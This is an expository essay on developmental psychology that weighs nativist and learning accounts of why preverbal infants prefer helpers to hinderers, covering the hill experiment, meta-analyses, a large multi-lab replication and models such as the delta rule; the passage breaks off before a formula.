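# Is Early Social Evaluation Innate or Learned? How to Tell the Accounts Apart

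## What infants do when they choose between a helper and a hinderer

Social evaluation means responding positively or negatively to an individual because of how it treated someone else. For example, an adult who sees a stranger give up a bus seat for another passenger tends to like the stranger, despite gaining nothing from the act. Since 2007, developmental psychologists have reported similar responses in babies under a year old. After watching a short show in which one character helps another and a third gets in the way, many infants reach for the helper or look at it longer.

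The origin of early social evaluation is a small part of an old question about morality. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) write in *Moral Development* that thinkers since antiquity have asked whether natural selection built morality into people or whether people learn it from experience. Babies matter to that question because they have had so little time to learn. Before asking why babies choose as they do, it helps to be clear about what they did and how reliably they do it.

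### The hill experiment

The first evidence came from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), which tested infants aged 6 and 10 months. The characters were simple shapes with eyes, shown on a model hill. The protagonist (the character with the goal) was a red circle called the climber. On each trial, the climber tried twice to get up the hill and fell back to the bottom both times. On its third attempt, either a helper pushed it up to the top or a hinderer pushed it back down.

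Each infant watched the two kinds of event repeatedly until its attention had dropped by an amount the experimenters had set beforehand. This procedure, called habituation, lets infants take in the events at their own pace and stops each of them at roughly the same level of boredom. An experimenter then presented the helper and the hinderer together, and the infant reached for one.

All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If infants chose at random, all 12 six-month-olds would reach for the helper in about one of every 4,000 experiments.

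Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom tested whether infants choose the helper just because they like things that push upwards. They showed other infants the same upward and downward pushes applied to an inanimate ball, which had no eyes and did not try to climb. These infants had no preference between the two pushers. The upward motion was therefore not enough to produce the choice, and it seemed to matter that the character being pushed was trying to get up the hill.

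A further experiment added a neutral character that neither helped nor hindered. Infants preferred the helper to the neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. These comparisons suggest that infants both liked the helper and disliked the hinderer, whereas a preference for the helper over the hinderer could come from either alone.

The ball control does not rule out every perceptual explanation. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, proposed that infants were responding to conspicuous perceptual events in the hill show, including the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, ran new experiments to answer them. This dispute is about what infants see in the show, which is a separate question from whether they reliably choose the helper.

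### What reaching and looking can show

Researchers infer what infants think of helpers and hinderers from three kinds of behaviour, and the three do not license the same conclusions.

Reaching is the most direct measure, since picking a character naturally suggests wanting it. But a reach is a single either/or response, so a faint preference and a strong one produce identical data. Reaching also requires some arm control, which rules out the youngest babies. The person offering the characters must not know which one helped, so it is usually an experimenter the baby has never met. A baby who is wary of strangers may grab whichever character is nearest, or neither.

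In preferential looking, the experimenter shows both characters side by side and measures how long the infant looks at each. This works with younger babies than reaching does. In a 2011 study by Hamlin and Wynn, one puppet returned a ball that the protagonist had dropped and another took it away. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that returned the ball, and three-month-olds looked at that puppet longer. Looking also gives a graded measurement over many seconds, whereas reaching gives a single choice. But looking longer at a character doesn't necessarily mean liking it, because people look at what is odd or worrying as well as at what attracts them. When planning their sample for *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) explicitly assumed that looking and reaching would agree and that both reflect evaluation.

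The third measure also uses looking time, but as evidence of what infants expect, not direct evidence of what they like. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so experimenters compare how long they look at different events. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom used this measure too. After habituation, they showed infants the climber moving towards either the helper or the hinderer. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, as though they had expected it to approach the helper. Six-month-olds looked equally long at both events, even though infants of that age had all reached for the helper. Either the looking test missed an expectation that the younger infants had, or infants can like the helper without expecting the climber to like it too.

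These two uses of looking are easy to confuse because the behaviour is the same. The interpretation depends on the design of the experiment. A longer look at the helper counts as liking when the two characters are simply on display, and a longer look at an event counts as surprise when something has just happened.

Even interpreting a long look as surprise needs care, because an unexpected event usually looks different as well. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) report a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 76 published and unpublished studies. They concluded that infants look longer at things that look new and, independently, at things that are new in meaning. This gives the method some support, since infants are not responding only to surface change. But experimenters cannot attribute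 any single long look to the infant's understanding until they have held the surface differences constant.

The three measures can show that an infant is drawn to the helper, or that it expected something else to happen, but they don't establish that it is making a moral judgment, which would require it to think, in some sense, that the helper did *right*. Dahl and Srinivasan report that scholars still debate how these preferences relate to the judgments of older children and adults.

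### How solid the effect is

In the 2007 study, 26 of 28 infants across the two ages (93%) chose the helper, a rate that new studies are unlikely to match. In 2018 Margoni and Surian pooled the studies then available and estimated that 68% of infants choose the prosocial character, the one that helps or otherwise behaves well. The estimate fell to 64% when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results.

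If the true rate is 64%, about 18 of 28 infants should choose the helper, and 26 or more would do so in only about one sample in 2,000. So if the pooled figure is roughly right for the hill show, the first experiment greatly overstated the effect.

Random choice would yield 50%, so the 64% figure could arise in at least two ways. Every infant might lean slightly towards the helper, or 28% might firmly prefer the helper while the other 72% pick at random (28 plus half of 72 is 64). With only one reach per infant, we can't distinguish between these possibilities. "Infants prefer helpers" describes an average, which could hold even if most infants in the sample had no preference.

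In a later update, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, Margoni and Tan (2026) pooled 181 effect sizes from 4,036 infants and toddlers aged up to 32 months and again arrived at 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 68%. They detected no publication bias, but studies with larger samples reported smaller effects. That pattern would be expected if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the failure to detect bias is only partly reassuring. The 64% also combines experiments on helping, comforting and fair sharing, so it is not an estimate for the hill experiment alone.

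Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) ran a much better test of the hill experiment, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They repeated it in 37 laboratories on five continents, using one standard procedure and a preregistered analysis plan. Hamlin, the first author of the 2007 study, was on the team. They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. In the social condition, where a climber was trying to get up the hill, 49.34% chose the helper. In the nonsocial condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

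The study was large enough to detect a preference of 64%, which is well beyond what chance would produce. With roughly half of the 567 infants in each condition, chance would move a result by about six percentage points either way. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the effect in the hill show is weaker than earlier estimates, is absent, or appears later in development.

*Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) reports that habituation had no overall effect on infants' choices when the two conditions were properly analysed together. It withdraws the paper's claim that infants who had habituated were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher (53.29%, against 49.21% of those who had not). That difference came from the nonsocial condition, where there was nobody to help. The withdrawn claim had seemed to offer some support for one possible defence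 of the original finding, that infants who never got bored with the show may not have taken it in.

The most recent positive result comes from Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, who used a different show. In their first experiment, they tested 24 eleven-month-olds at home over video calls. A bear played with a ball and dropped it near one of two rabbits. The bear turned and opened its arms three times, as if asking for the ball. One rabbit always rolled it back, and the other always ran off with it. After four trials with each rabbit, the infants saw both on screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked whom they liked. On average, they looked at the helper for 10.06 seconds and the hinderer for 6.58, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. The person who measured their looking did not know which rabbit was the helper.

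That is a large effect in a small sample, like the 2007 result, and it deserves some of the same caution. The effect was also not clear in two further experiments, in which one of the two rabbits acted out of character in one of its five turns. When the odd act came last, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and the evidence for a preference depended on the analysis used. When the odd act came first, 35 of 69 did, which is about what chance would produce.

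Woo and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the ball show succeeded where the hill show failed: the ball show produces bigger effects, as the 2018 meta-analysis indicated; looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching; and the 37 laboratories tested soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when babies may have been unusually wary of strangers. These are reasonable guesses, but the first two are hard to reconcile with Margoni and Tan's finding that the preference was largely stable across types of scenario and measure, and the third is hard to check now.

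The sensible working assumption is that infants, on average, modestly favour prosocial characters across many kinds of show, though there is real doubt about the size of this tendency and no good evidence for it in the hill show. Any argument that depends on every six-month-old picking the helper relies on a sample of 12 babies.

### Why an early preference looked inborn

The evidence was simpler in 2007, and the finding made an impression because six-month-olds cannot talk and nobody has explained to them that helping is good. If they already favour helpers, the preference does not come from instruction. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom wrote in their abstract that the early emergence of social evaluation supports the view that it is a biological adaptation, meaning a capacity that natural selection favoured because it was useful. It is useful because an animal that lives in groups does better if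 it can tell who is likely to help or harm it.

It also mattered that the infants were bystanders. A baby who likes the person who feeds it may only have learned to associate a face with milk, but no one in the hill show had ever done anything for the baby. In a passage that Goldman, a science journalist, quoted in *Scientific American*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom said that the infants' evaluations "do not stem from infants' own experiences with the actors involved". They took this impartiality to be one crucial component of genuine moral judgment. A preference that is both very early and impartial looks a good deal like the beginnings of a moral sense that nobody taught. Hamlin (2013) later argued for such a sense in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, calling it an innate moral core.

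However, infants who have never seen these characters may still have learned about helping from other experience. A six-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours, many of them with people who pick it up when it cries and hand back the things it drops. Whether that is enough to learn from depends on what there is to learn and how good infants are at learning it. Some researchers have therefore since tested babies a few days old in maternity wards. The failure of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories does not show that the preference is learned, because an innate capacity can take more than ten months to mature, as teeth and puberty do.

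## What the innate accounts claim

Researchers who think early social evaluation has an innate basis disagree about what that basis is. Some think infants have unlearned moral abilities. Others think infants have only unlearned knowledge of people and relationships, from which children later build a morality. All are nativists, and they often cite the same experiments, but a result that supports one position can count against another.

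### The moral core

The best-known position is that of Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, who ran the hill experiment together. *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core* (Woo, Tan and Hamlin, 2022) defines the moral core as a set of primitive abilities for understanding and evaluating morally relevant actions, which "do not rely wholly on socialization and learning". According to *Evidence for core social goal understanding (and, perhaps, core morality)* (Hamlin, 2024), such abilities might let an inexperienced infant pick out the acts that matter morally, respond to them and to the individuals behind them as good or bad, and form expectations about what those individuals will do next.

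"Moral" here means that infants evaluate acts such as helping, harming and sharing fairly, and that they do so as bystanders. It doesn't imply that a six-month-old thinks people ought to help. The account also leaves a lot to learning. Caregivers talk to toddlers about harm the toddlers have done, and children think about it for themselves. Woo and colleagues hold that these experiences extend the core, whereas traditional accounts say they create morality from scratch.

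Proponents of the innate accounts argue mainly from the infants' age. They concede that six-month-olds have been helped and hindered themselves, and might extend the feelings this gave them to events that involve other people. Three-month-olds have had less chance to do so. When Hamlin and colleagues showed three-month-olds the hill events in 2010, the infants looked equally long at the helper and a neutral character, and less at the hinderer than at either. Babies may therefore dislike hindering before they like helping.

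The failed replication of the hill show weakens this result, although the replication tested older infants. Evidence from the three-month-olds who watched the ball show can also support the argument from age. Even so, Woo and colleagues say only that the early age makes experience less likely to be solely responsible.

One way to refute the moral core account would be to show that infants respond only to how helping looks. In another of Hamlin and Wynn's puppet shows, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. The helper opens the lid, and the hinderer slams it shut. Infants aged five and nine months reached for the helper, but they had no preference when an inanimate claw replaced the struggling puppet. If they had preferred the lid-opener in both cases, the account would have lost much of its support.

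The word "wholly" in the definition makes it harder to say what evidence about learning would refute this account. A baby who started with a faint unlearned liking for one kind of social event, and learned everything else from its caregivers, would still fit the definition.

### Principles about how people should act

Most of the evidence for the moral core concerns whom infants like. According to Woo and colleagues, infants have not reliably looked longer at hindering than at helping in the hill, ball or box shows, so they seem to prefer helpers without expecting people to help. The developmental psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues give expectations a much larger role. They propose that infants start with a few abstract principles about how individuals should treat one another, covering fairness, harm avoidance, support for one's own group, authority and reciprocity. Infants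 then learn the details from experience, such as who belongs to the group and who is in charge.

Thomas reviews several experiments relevant to these principles in *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*. Infants aged 4, 9 and 19 months expected a person to divide two items equally between two characters, but not between two inanimate objects. In another experiment, 21-month-olds watched two characters who had been asked to tidy up some toys. The toddlers expected the characters to get equal rewards if both tidied, but if only one did, they expected that one to get more. Toddlers who merely liked symmetrical displays would have expected equal rewards in both cases.

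A principle of group support might also explain why infants don't expect helping on the hill. Seventeen-month-olds expected individuals who called themselves by the same label to support each other, but the hill characters had no evident group in common. The principle of harm avoidance is harder to reconcile with these results. If pushing a struggling climber downhill counts as harm, infants should find it surprising, and they apparently don't.

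Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, say more about what a concept of fairness would have to contain. It should apply only to agents, be impartial between recipients, and make a fair division obligatory, so that an unfair one deserves blame. They find evidence that infants are sensitive to agency and impartiality, but they claim only initial support for obligation, from studies that link infants' evaluations to praise, reproach, reward and punishment.

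The evidence is thinnest for obligation, the part of the account that would make it a theory of morality in the ordinary sense. An infant can expect equal shares because people usually share equally, just as it can expect dinner after a bath, without thinking that anyone has done wrong when the pattern breaks. It is also unsettled whether these expectations are universal. If infants in a society that divides food by rank expected unequal shares from the start, that would count heavily against a built-in principle of equal division, though a defender could reply that the principle of authority had overridden it. Because the account includes several principles, it can fit many patterns of results unless its proponents say in advance which principle should take priority.

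### Spelke's two social systems

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, is probably the best-known nativist in the study of infants, and she rejects the moral core. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) proposes six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each is ancient, works automatically and unconsciously from birth, and lasts for life. Their contents are abstract. The object system, for example, represents solidity, which applies to cars and grapes alike.

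Two of the six systems deal with people. The agent system represents individuals as causing events and pursuing goals efficiently. The social being system represents them as having experiences that others can share, engaging with one another and forming lasting relationships. For example, the agent system handles a mother reaching for a cup, and the social being system handles her smiling at her baby.

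Adults combine the two without effort, but in Spelke's theory young infants can't, because core systems compete for attention. Infants can represent a set of things as objects or as a number, for instance, but not both at once. A young infant watching the ball show can understand that the bear wants its ball, or that the bear and the rabbit are engaged with each other, but not that the rabbit rolls the ball back *because* the bear wants it. Spelke thinks infants begin to make this connection at around 10 months, as they start learning language, which lets them combine ideas from different systems.

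So Spelke holds that knowledge of agents and social beings is unlearned, but that children learn to understand helping, giving, and right and wrong. She is closer to the learning accounts than to Hamlin on the origin of social evaluation.

### The dispute over social goals

Spelke and Hamlin disagree about whether young infants have the concept of a social goal, meaning a goal that concerns what another individual wants. Spelke's argument runs roughly as follows:

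1. Helping has a social goal, since the helper acts so that someone else can get what they want.
2. To understand a social goal, an infant must think of the same individuals as agents and as social beings at the same time.
3. Infants cannot do this before about 10 months.
4. So younger infants do not understand helping as helping.
5. Core moral knowledge would require that understanding, so infants have no core morality.

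Hamlin accepts the link between morality and social goals, and grants that arguments for core morality would be moot if young infants lacked the concept of a social goal. But Hamlin denies that infants have to assemble this concept from two systems, and treats it as a core concept that they can use well before 10 months. An earlier reply, *Core morality?* (Hamlin, 2023), makes the same case from evidence that young infants understand social goals and intentions.

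Spelke therefore needs another explanation for why infants under 10 months choose helpers. She suggests that they may be favouring a character whose imitation shows social engagement, since helpers usually move in the same way as the protagonist. Hamlin answers with experiments in which infants preferred helpers to characters that only imitated. She also cites a second group of studies, which bear more directly on the argument because they separate what a character intends from what it achieves.

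In one experiment, eight-month-olds preferred a character who tried and failed to help over one who tried and failed to hinder. In another, by Brandon Woo and Spelke, eight-month-olds preferred a character who wrongly believed it was helping over one who helped without knowing it. In a third, four- and nine-month-olds preferred someone who tried and failed to share equally over someone who tried and failed to share unequally. Nobody received anything in that experiment, so the infants could not have been judging by results.

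In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) replies that it is still unclear why the infants chose as they did. After watching a protagonist fail repeatedly, infants may see the character who completes the action as a better agent rather than a better social partner. Or they may find helpers interesting because helpers sometimes act on objects and sometimes engage with others.

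These explanations work better for the ordinary shows than for the ones about intentions. A character who tries to help but fails hasn't completed anything, so infants would have to judge its competence by its efforts. A hinderer who takes a ball away from a bear also acts on an object and engages with another character. A modified version of Spelke's alternatives may still work, but as stated they don't obviously predict that infants will favour the character who meant well.

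Her positive case for learning has two parts. One is that evaluation develops gradually, with negative responses often appearing before positive ones. This counts against innateness on Spelke's definition, but not on the looser definition of Woo and colleagues. Spelke counts a system as innate only if it already works at the infant's first informative encounter with the things it applies to, so a preference that emerges slowly doesn't qualify.

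Someone may push a climber uphill to help or to get the climber out of the way. The two pushes can look identical, but only the first is praiseworthy, so a moral evaluation has to distinguish them. Spelke also argues that core knowledge cannot readily distinguish two interpretations of the same visible action, because it builds on perception.

If Spelke is right about that, then an eight-month-old who can tell well-meant help from accidental help is not using core knowledge to do so. She allows that infants may learn, before they have much language, which actions tend to go with friendly or unfriendly behaviour, and that this may influence whom they like. Hamlin could therefore be right about what eight-month-olds understand without having shown that the understanding is innate. Clear proof that five-month-olds understand social goals would refute Spelke's timetable and her claim that infants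 need language to combine the two systems, but not her claim that the systems exist.

### A defence that gives infants both

Geraci, Borzì and Franchin (2025), in *Early markers of atypical socio-moral development*, side with Hamlin, but they propose that infants have a social core and a moral core that work together. In their account, affiliative acts, such as approaching someone, are prosocial in a basic, non-moral way, and infants evaluate them by attributing an intention. Helping and fair sharing have moral value, and infants evaluate them by making a value judgment.

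Proponents of innate accounts rely partly on how early the preferences appear. They cite work in which five-day-old babies looked more at approach than at avoidance, and more at helping than at hindering. They also cite work in which newly hatched chicks preferred a character that approached to one that repelled it.

The evidence for *two* mechanisms is less convincing. Geraci and colleagues report that researchers who compared infants' preferences for affiliative and for prosocial characters within the same scenarios usually found no significant difference. A single, non-moral liking for friendly behaviour would produce the same result, so this gives no particular reason to add a moral core. Another problem is that four-month-olds showed no preference between an approaching character and one that repelled it, although eight-month-olds looked longer at the approaching one. If newborns already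 favour approach, then either the preference disappears and returns or the experiments are measuring different things.

### How fixed is the social being system?

Jenkin and Markson criticize Spelke's account by arguing that the social being system is revisable, unlike the other core systems. Spelke takes up this argument in her response to commentaries. Face recognition is one reason to think so. Newborns distinguish faces of all races about equally well, but from around six months they become worse at distinguishing faces from races they rarely see, and practice can prevent or reverse the decline. Infants' grasp of solidity does not seem to change in this way. On this view the system is innate, but the people around the infant help shape what the infant values.

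Spelke replies that core knowledge stays the same while perception changes. On her account, as children see more faces of a familiar race, they perceive those faces faster and more vividly, and later they acquire explicit beliefs about social groups. She describes these as largely untested predictions, and they seem hard to test because infants' behaviour always reflects perception and core knowledge together.

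If experience can reshape the social being system within months, any form of nativism can explain less, because we can't infer from the system's existence at birth which of a nine-month-old's preferences are unlearned.

### Relationships instead of character

Ashley Thomas, also at Harvard, proposes that infants have core knowledge of social relationships. In an example Thomas gives, you see one subway passenger return another's dropped wallet. You would probably conclude that the person is kind and expect them to be kind to other people too. If both passengers wore the same baseball team's hat, you might expect the kindness to extend to other fans. But if they had kissed a moment earlier, you would take them for a couple and learn little about how either treats strangers.

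Thomas thinks infants can draw the last kind of conclusion. Following the anthropologist Alan Fiske, Thomas distinguishes three models of relationship: communal sharing, in which people treat themselves as one; authority ranking, in which one person ranks above another; and equality matching, in which separate individuals keep their exchanges in balance. Each relationship also has a strength, which reflects how committed and obliged the two people are to each other.

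Infants still have to learn much of this, such as whether taking off a head covering in front of someone signals intimacy where they live. But they may need little or no experience to connect physical size with rank, or shared saliva with closeness. Thomas leaves open whether the three models are innate. Infants might instead build them from a simpler idea, that two people are connected, together with a general ability to recognise order and equality.

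Thomas's proposal would be hard to defend if infants routinely treated a kind act as evidence of a general disposition. Thomas cites several studies in which they apparently did not, including one where infants expected a giver to keep giving to the same character but not to a new one. The support is strongest for communal sharing, though, and Thomas says existing studies offer only hints that infants represent the strength of a relationship.

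Powell and Tompkins (2026), in *Relational models are too elaborate for basic social relationship reasoning*, object that many simple interactions don't contain enough information to tell the models apart. An infant who sees one person comfort another may be unable to tell whether they are equals or parent and child. Aydin and Carpendale (2026) reject the claim of innate knowledge altogether and argue that infants come to understand relationships gradually, by taking part in them.

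Thomas's proposal allows a reading of the helper experiments that the idea of a moral core tends to obscure. An infant might take the helper's push as a sign that the helper and the climber are close. That inference is social, but it doesn't involve judging the helper's character, and it doesn't by itself explain why the *infant* should want the helper. Thomas treats the connection with a moral core as an open question, and infants may well represent both relationships and dispositions.

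### What "innate moral sense" can mean

The weakest innateness claim is that some unlearned bias makes infants respond differently to friendly and unfriendly behaviour, and that morality later builds on it. Hamlin's cautious suggestion in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* that some aspects of the moral sense "may be built-in" could be true even if little more than this bias is innate. Spelke could accept this weakest claim while denying that infants have any moral knowledge. Many people who think infants learn to evaluate others could accept it too, since every learner has to start with some biases.

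The strongest claim is that babies are born with moral principles and regard some acts as wrong. Popular writing tends toward this view. In *The Moral Life of Babies*, Bloom writes that humans have a rudimentary moral sense "from the very start of life" and that "some sense of good and evil seems to be bred in the bone". The handbook chapter *Moral Babies?* (2025) argues more cautiously that infants in their first year prefer morally good characters and have expectations about them.

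Infants' modest preference for prosocial characters is some evidence for the weakest innateness claim, if experience can't explain the preference, but hardly any evidence for the strongest.

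## What the learning accounts claim, and how a learner could get there

On a learning account, infants acquire social evaluation through general learning from experience, without built-in moral content. To learn from the hill show, a baby must at least start out able to tell the characters apart, like or dislike something that happens, and remember which character was there at the time. Researchers who favor learning accounts disagree about how much more an infant needs. Some also deny that a preference for helpers is part of morality, which changes what they have to explain.

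### Liking whoever was there when something nice happened

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, Scarf and colleagues proposed that simple associations could explain the hill result. They noticed that the climber collided with both the helper and the hinderer, and supposed that infants dislike the collision. But the climber bounced up and down only after reaching the top with the helper, and infants might enjoy the bouncing more than they disliked the collision. They would then prefer the helper because they associated it with the bouncing as well as the collision, and the hinderer only with the collision.

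The delta rule, a standard formula for this kind of learning, shows how a preference could build up:

change in value = learning rate × (outcome − expected outcome)

The value is both how much the infant likes a character and the outcome the infant expects when that character appears. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one surprise changes the value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision is worth −0.4 to the infant and a bounce +1. A helping trial is then worth 0.6 in total and a hindering trial −0.4. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and both characters start at 0. On the first helping trial the infant expects 0 and gets 0.6, so the helper's value rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. On the second helping trial the infant already expects 0.3, so the value rises by only 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15.

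| After | Helper | Hinderer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trial each | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 trials each | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| 3 trials each | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| 4 trials each | 0.56 | −0.38 |

A neutral character takes part in neither event, so it stays at 0. The rule therefore ranks the helper above the neutral character and the neutral character above the hinderer, as the infants did in 2007.

Scarf and colleagues then varied when the climber bounced, using three groups of 16 ten-month-olds. When it bounced only at the top, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. The delta rule gives the same pattern, since moving the bounce swaps the two columns of the table, and a bounce in both places makes them equal. In a separate experiment without bouncing, 7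 of 8 infants preferred a neutral character to the helper, as expected if only the collision matters. Infants who were evaluating helpfulness should have chosen the helper in all of these tests.

Other results can be fitted this way a little too easily. Three-month-olds in the 2010 study disliked the hinderer but did not prefer the helper to a neutral character. Scarf and colleagues suggest that babies this young may find the bouncing less appealing. If we lower the bounce's value from 1 to 0.4, it exactly cancels the collision, so the helper stays level with the neutral character while the hinderer still falls below it. But a higher value would have fitted a preference for the helper just as well, and Scarf and colleagues offer no separate measure of how much three-month-olds enjoy bouncing.

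Hamlin replied by showing 6- to 11-month-olds the videos from both laboratories. The climber bounced at the top in both sets. With her own videos, 20 of 24 infants chose the helper, but with Scarf's only 9 of 24 did, so the bounce wasn't enough to produce a preference. She then made new videos to separate the effect of the bounce from that of the climber's gaze, which hints at where it wants to go. When the climber gazed uphill and never bounced, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. When it bounced but its pupils were loose, so that its gaze wasn't fixed uphill, 12 of 25 did. The delta rule described above predicts the opposite pattern.

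These results count against the bounce explanation in particular. But both sides tested groups of 8 to 25 infants, and Lucca and colleagues later found no preference when they used the same show with a far larger sample. Neither set of experiments is a firm basis for choosing between the explanations.

The more lasting difficulty is that the delta rule doesn't specify what infants find pleasant. If they enjoy a bounce, they can learn to prefer helpers without any social understanding. If they enjoy seeing the climber reach its goal, the same rule produces that preference even without a bounce, but infants must then recognise a stranger's goal and enjoy seeing it achieved. By treating that outcome as pleasant, the learning account assumes most of what nativists want to explain. A defender of learning would have to say where the enjoyment came from, perhaps from the many times the infant's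 own success felt good.

Learning by simple association requires very little data. Infants in Hamlin's experiments lost interest after eight or nine events on average, and they could have learned the preference from those events alone. A baby could therefore succeed, however little experience it had before the experiment, as soon as it could tell the characters apart and link them to an outcome, which might be within the first few months.

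Trial-by-trial learning should also make the order of events matter when a character acts inconsistently. With a constant learning rate, recent events count for more than earlier ones, so one out-of-character act should weaken infants' preference more at the end of a show than at the start. In the rabbit experiments by Woo and colleagues, the preference was if anything slightly weaker when the out-of-character act came first, but the difference is too small to refute the delta rule.

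### Learning about combinations

Some of infants' preferences are harder to explain with simple association. Eight-month-olds prefer a character who helps a recipient that has behaved well to one who harms it, but they prefer the character who harms it if the recipient has harmed others. Earlier research had not found this pattern in younger infants, but Hamlin (2014), in *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants*, found it at 4.5 months when the infants were first habituated to the events.

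A fixed liking for helping cannot produce both preferences. Suppose the infant adds a value for the act to a value for the recipient. Both acts in a comparison have the same recipient, so the recipient's value cancels out, leaving only the value of the act. Helping would then have to be worth more than harming in one case and less in the other. Scarf and colleagues say that association can also explain the eight-month-olds' choices, but the infant would have to learn about *combinations* of act and recipient.

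Connectionist networks consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths after each example to reduce the network's error, much as the delta rule adjusts a value. Units in the middle of the network can come to respond to a combination, such as harm done to a harmer. *Moral masters or moral apprentices?* (Benton and Lapan, 2022) offers a connectionist account of how preverbal infants evaluate others.

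A working model of this type can show that a general learning mechanism is able to produce infants' choices, but not that babies learn to make them this way. Even so, the result matters because the case for innateness rests partly on the difficulty of imagining how a baby could have learned to make those choices.

How much we can learn from such a model also depends on what its designers feed into it. If one input unit switches on for helping and another for hindering, the network doesn't have to work out the difference from moving shapes, as a baby does. If the training signal rewards the network for favouring helpers, the designers have supplied that preference as well. Success by a network that received only shapes, movements and faces, in roughly the proportions a baby encounters, would be far better evidence for learning. The age at which the model predicts an infant could succeed depends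 on the same choices. A network may need thousands of passes through its examples, and researchers would then have to test whether a six-month-old has had equivalent experience.

### Building morality through everyday interaction

Constructivists think children work out morality for themselves by making sense of their dealings with other people. In *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, Dahl and Killen (2018) define morality as norms about other people's welfare, rights, fairness and justice. By this definition, a child has morality when it judges acts right or wrong out of concern for these, so liking a helpful puppet doesn't count as morality.

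Constructivists also disagree with theories that children adopt their parents' values. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if adults had allowed it. A child who had only absorbed adults' rules would have little basis for objecting to them. Most children do, however, think the people in charge can change dress codes.

Dahl and Killen use helping to show how a child might learn to evaluate social behavior. Around their first birthday, most infants start handing back things an adult has dropped. Dahl and Killen think they do it because they like joining in. Infants who help on one trial may not help on the next, even though helping takes almost no effort, and they often prefer to play. During the second year they become more helpful on average, but they also hit and kick people more, sometimes for no visible reason and without any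 sign of anger. A child who cared about others' welfare in general would presumably hit and kick less. Family members encourage the helping and disapprove of the hitting, and the child gradually works out why.

This account is least definite about what infants start with. Kärtner and Köster (2024), in *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system*, propose a similar account that says more about this. In their view, infants begin with biologically prepared biases, such as an interest in faces, which become stable abilities only through interaction. At around four months, for example, babies begin to make more mature, vowel-like sounds. Caregivers respond more to these than to other noises, so the babies make more of them, and the caregivers come to expect more. Kärtner and Köster apply this idea to self-awareness, helping and social learning. To extend it to a baby's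 choice between two puppets, someone would have to say what the baby does that caregivers respond to.

Aydin and Carpendale (2026), in *Relationships do not depend on prior knowledge, instead knowledge develops within relationships*, make a similar argument against Thomas's account of core knowledge of relationships. They argue that infants' bodies play a part in how this knowledge develops, presumably because a baby that can't walk or feed itself has to spend its day interacting with other people.

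Constructivists think children need years of experience to develop moral judgment, and the ages they propose reflect that. Dahl and Killen put the first categorical judgments of right and wrong at three to four years. Dahl and Srinivasan think children have a moral perspective by their third birthday, when they often protest if a puppet destroys someone's property and show guilt about their own misbehaviour. Dahl and Killen find clear evidence of judgments about helping only by age eight, though they think children probably make them earlier.

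Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, think the first moral insight comes earlier, at around 18 to 24 months, when children recognise themselves and distinguish themselves from others. Children can then understand that someone else is sad when they themselves are not, and so feel for that person. Ruffman and Kong also review the tasks that nativists rely on, including those on helpers, fairness and aggression, and argue that problems of replication and interpretation leave no clear evidence of an early moral core.

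That date depends on which kind of self-awareness matters. Kärtner and Köster think self-awareness emerges in the first months of life, as caregivers mirror babies' feelings back to them. Ruffman and Kong mean something more explicit. If the simpler kind were enough for empathy, their argument for a late start would be weaker. They also disagree with Dahl and Killen about what to count, since a two-year-old can comfort a crying child without being able to judge that it was wrong to make the child cry.

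None of this explains why a six-month-old reaches for the helper. Dahl and Killen point out that infants' preferences are relative, so an infant who picks one puppet over another may not think there is anything wrong with the other. Infants also favour puppets that share their taste in food. Constructivists could accept that the liking for helpers is wholly unlearned and still say that children construct their morality later. They disagree with Hamlin largely about whether to call the early preference "moral".

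Dahl and Killen think the division between innate and learned is a mistake. They are right that every ability depends on both genes and environment, but we can still ask where the information comes from. A rose needs water to flower, yet the water doesn't determine the shape of the petals. Similarly, infants may need company to develop normally even if company doesn't teach them to prefer helpers.

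### Learning how much other people count

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) combines a given structure with learned values. The learner already understands that one person can care about another's welfare, but must learn how much different people count, which varies from place to place. For instance, some societies regard favouring a relative as corruption, and others as a duty.

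They write the value of an outcome to an agent as follows:

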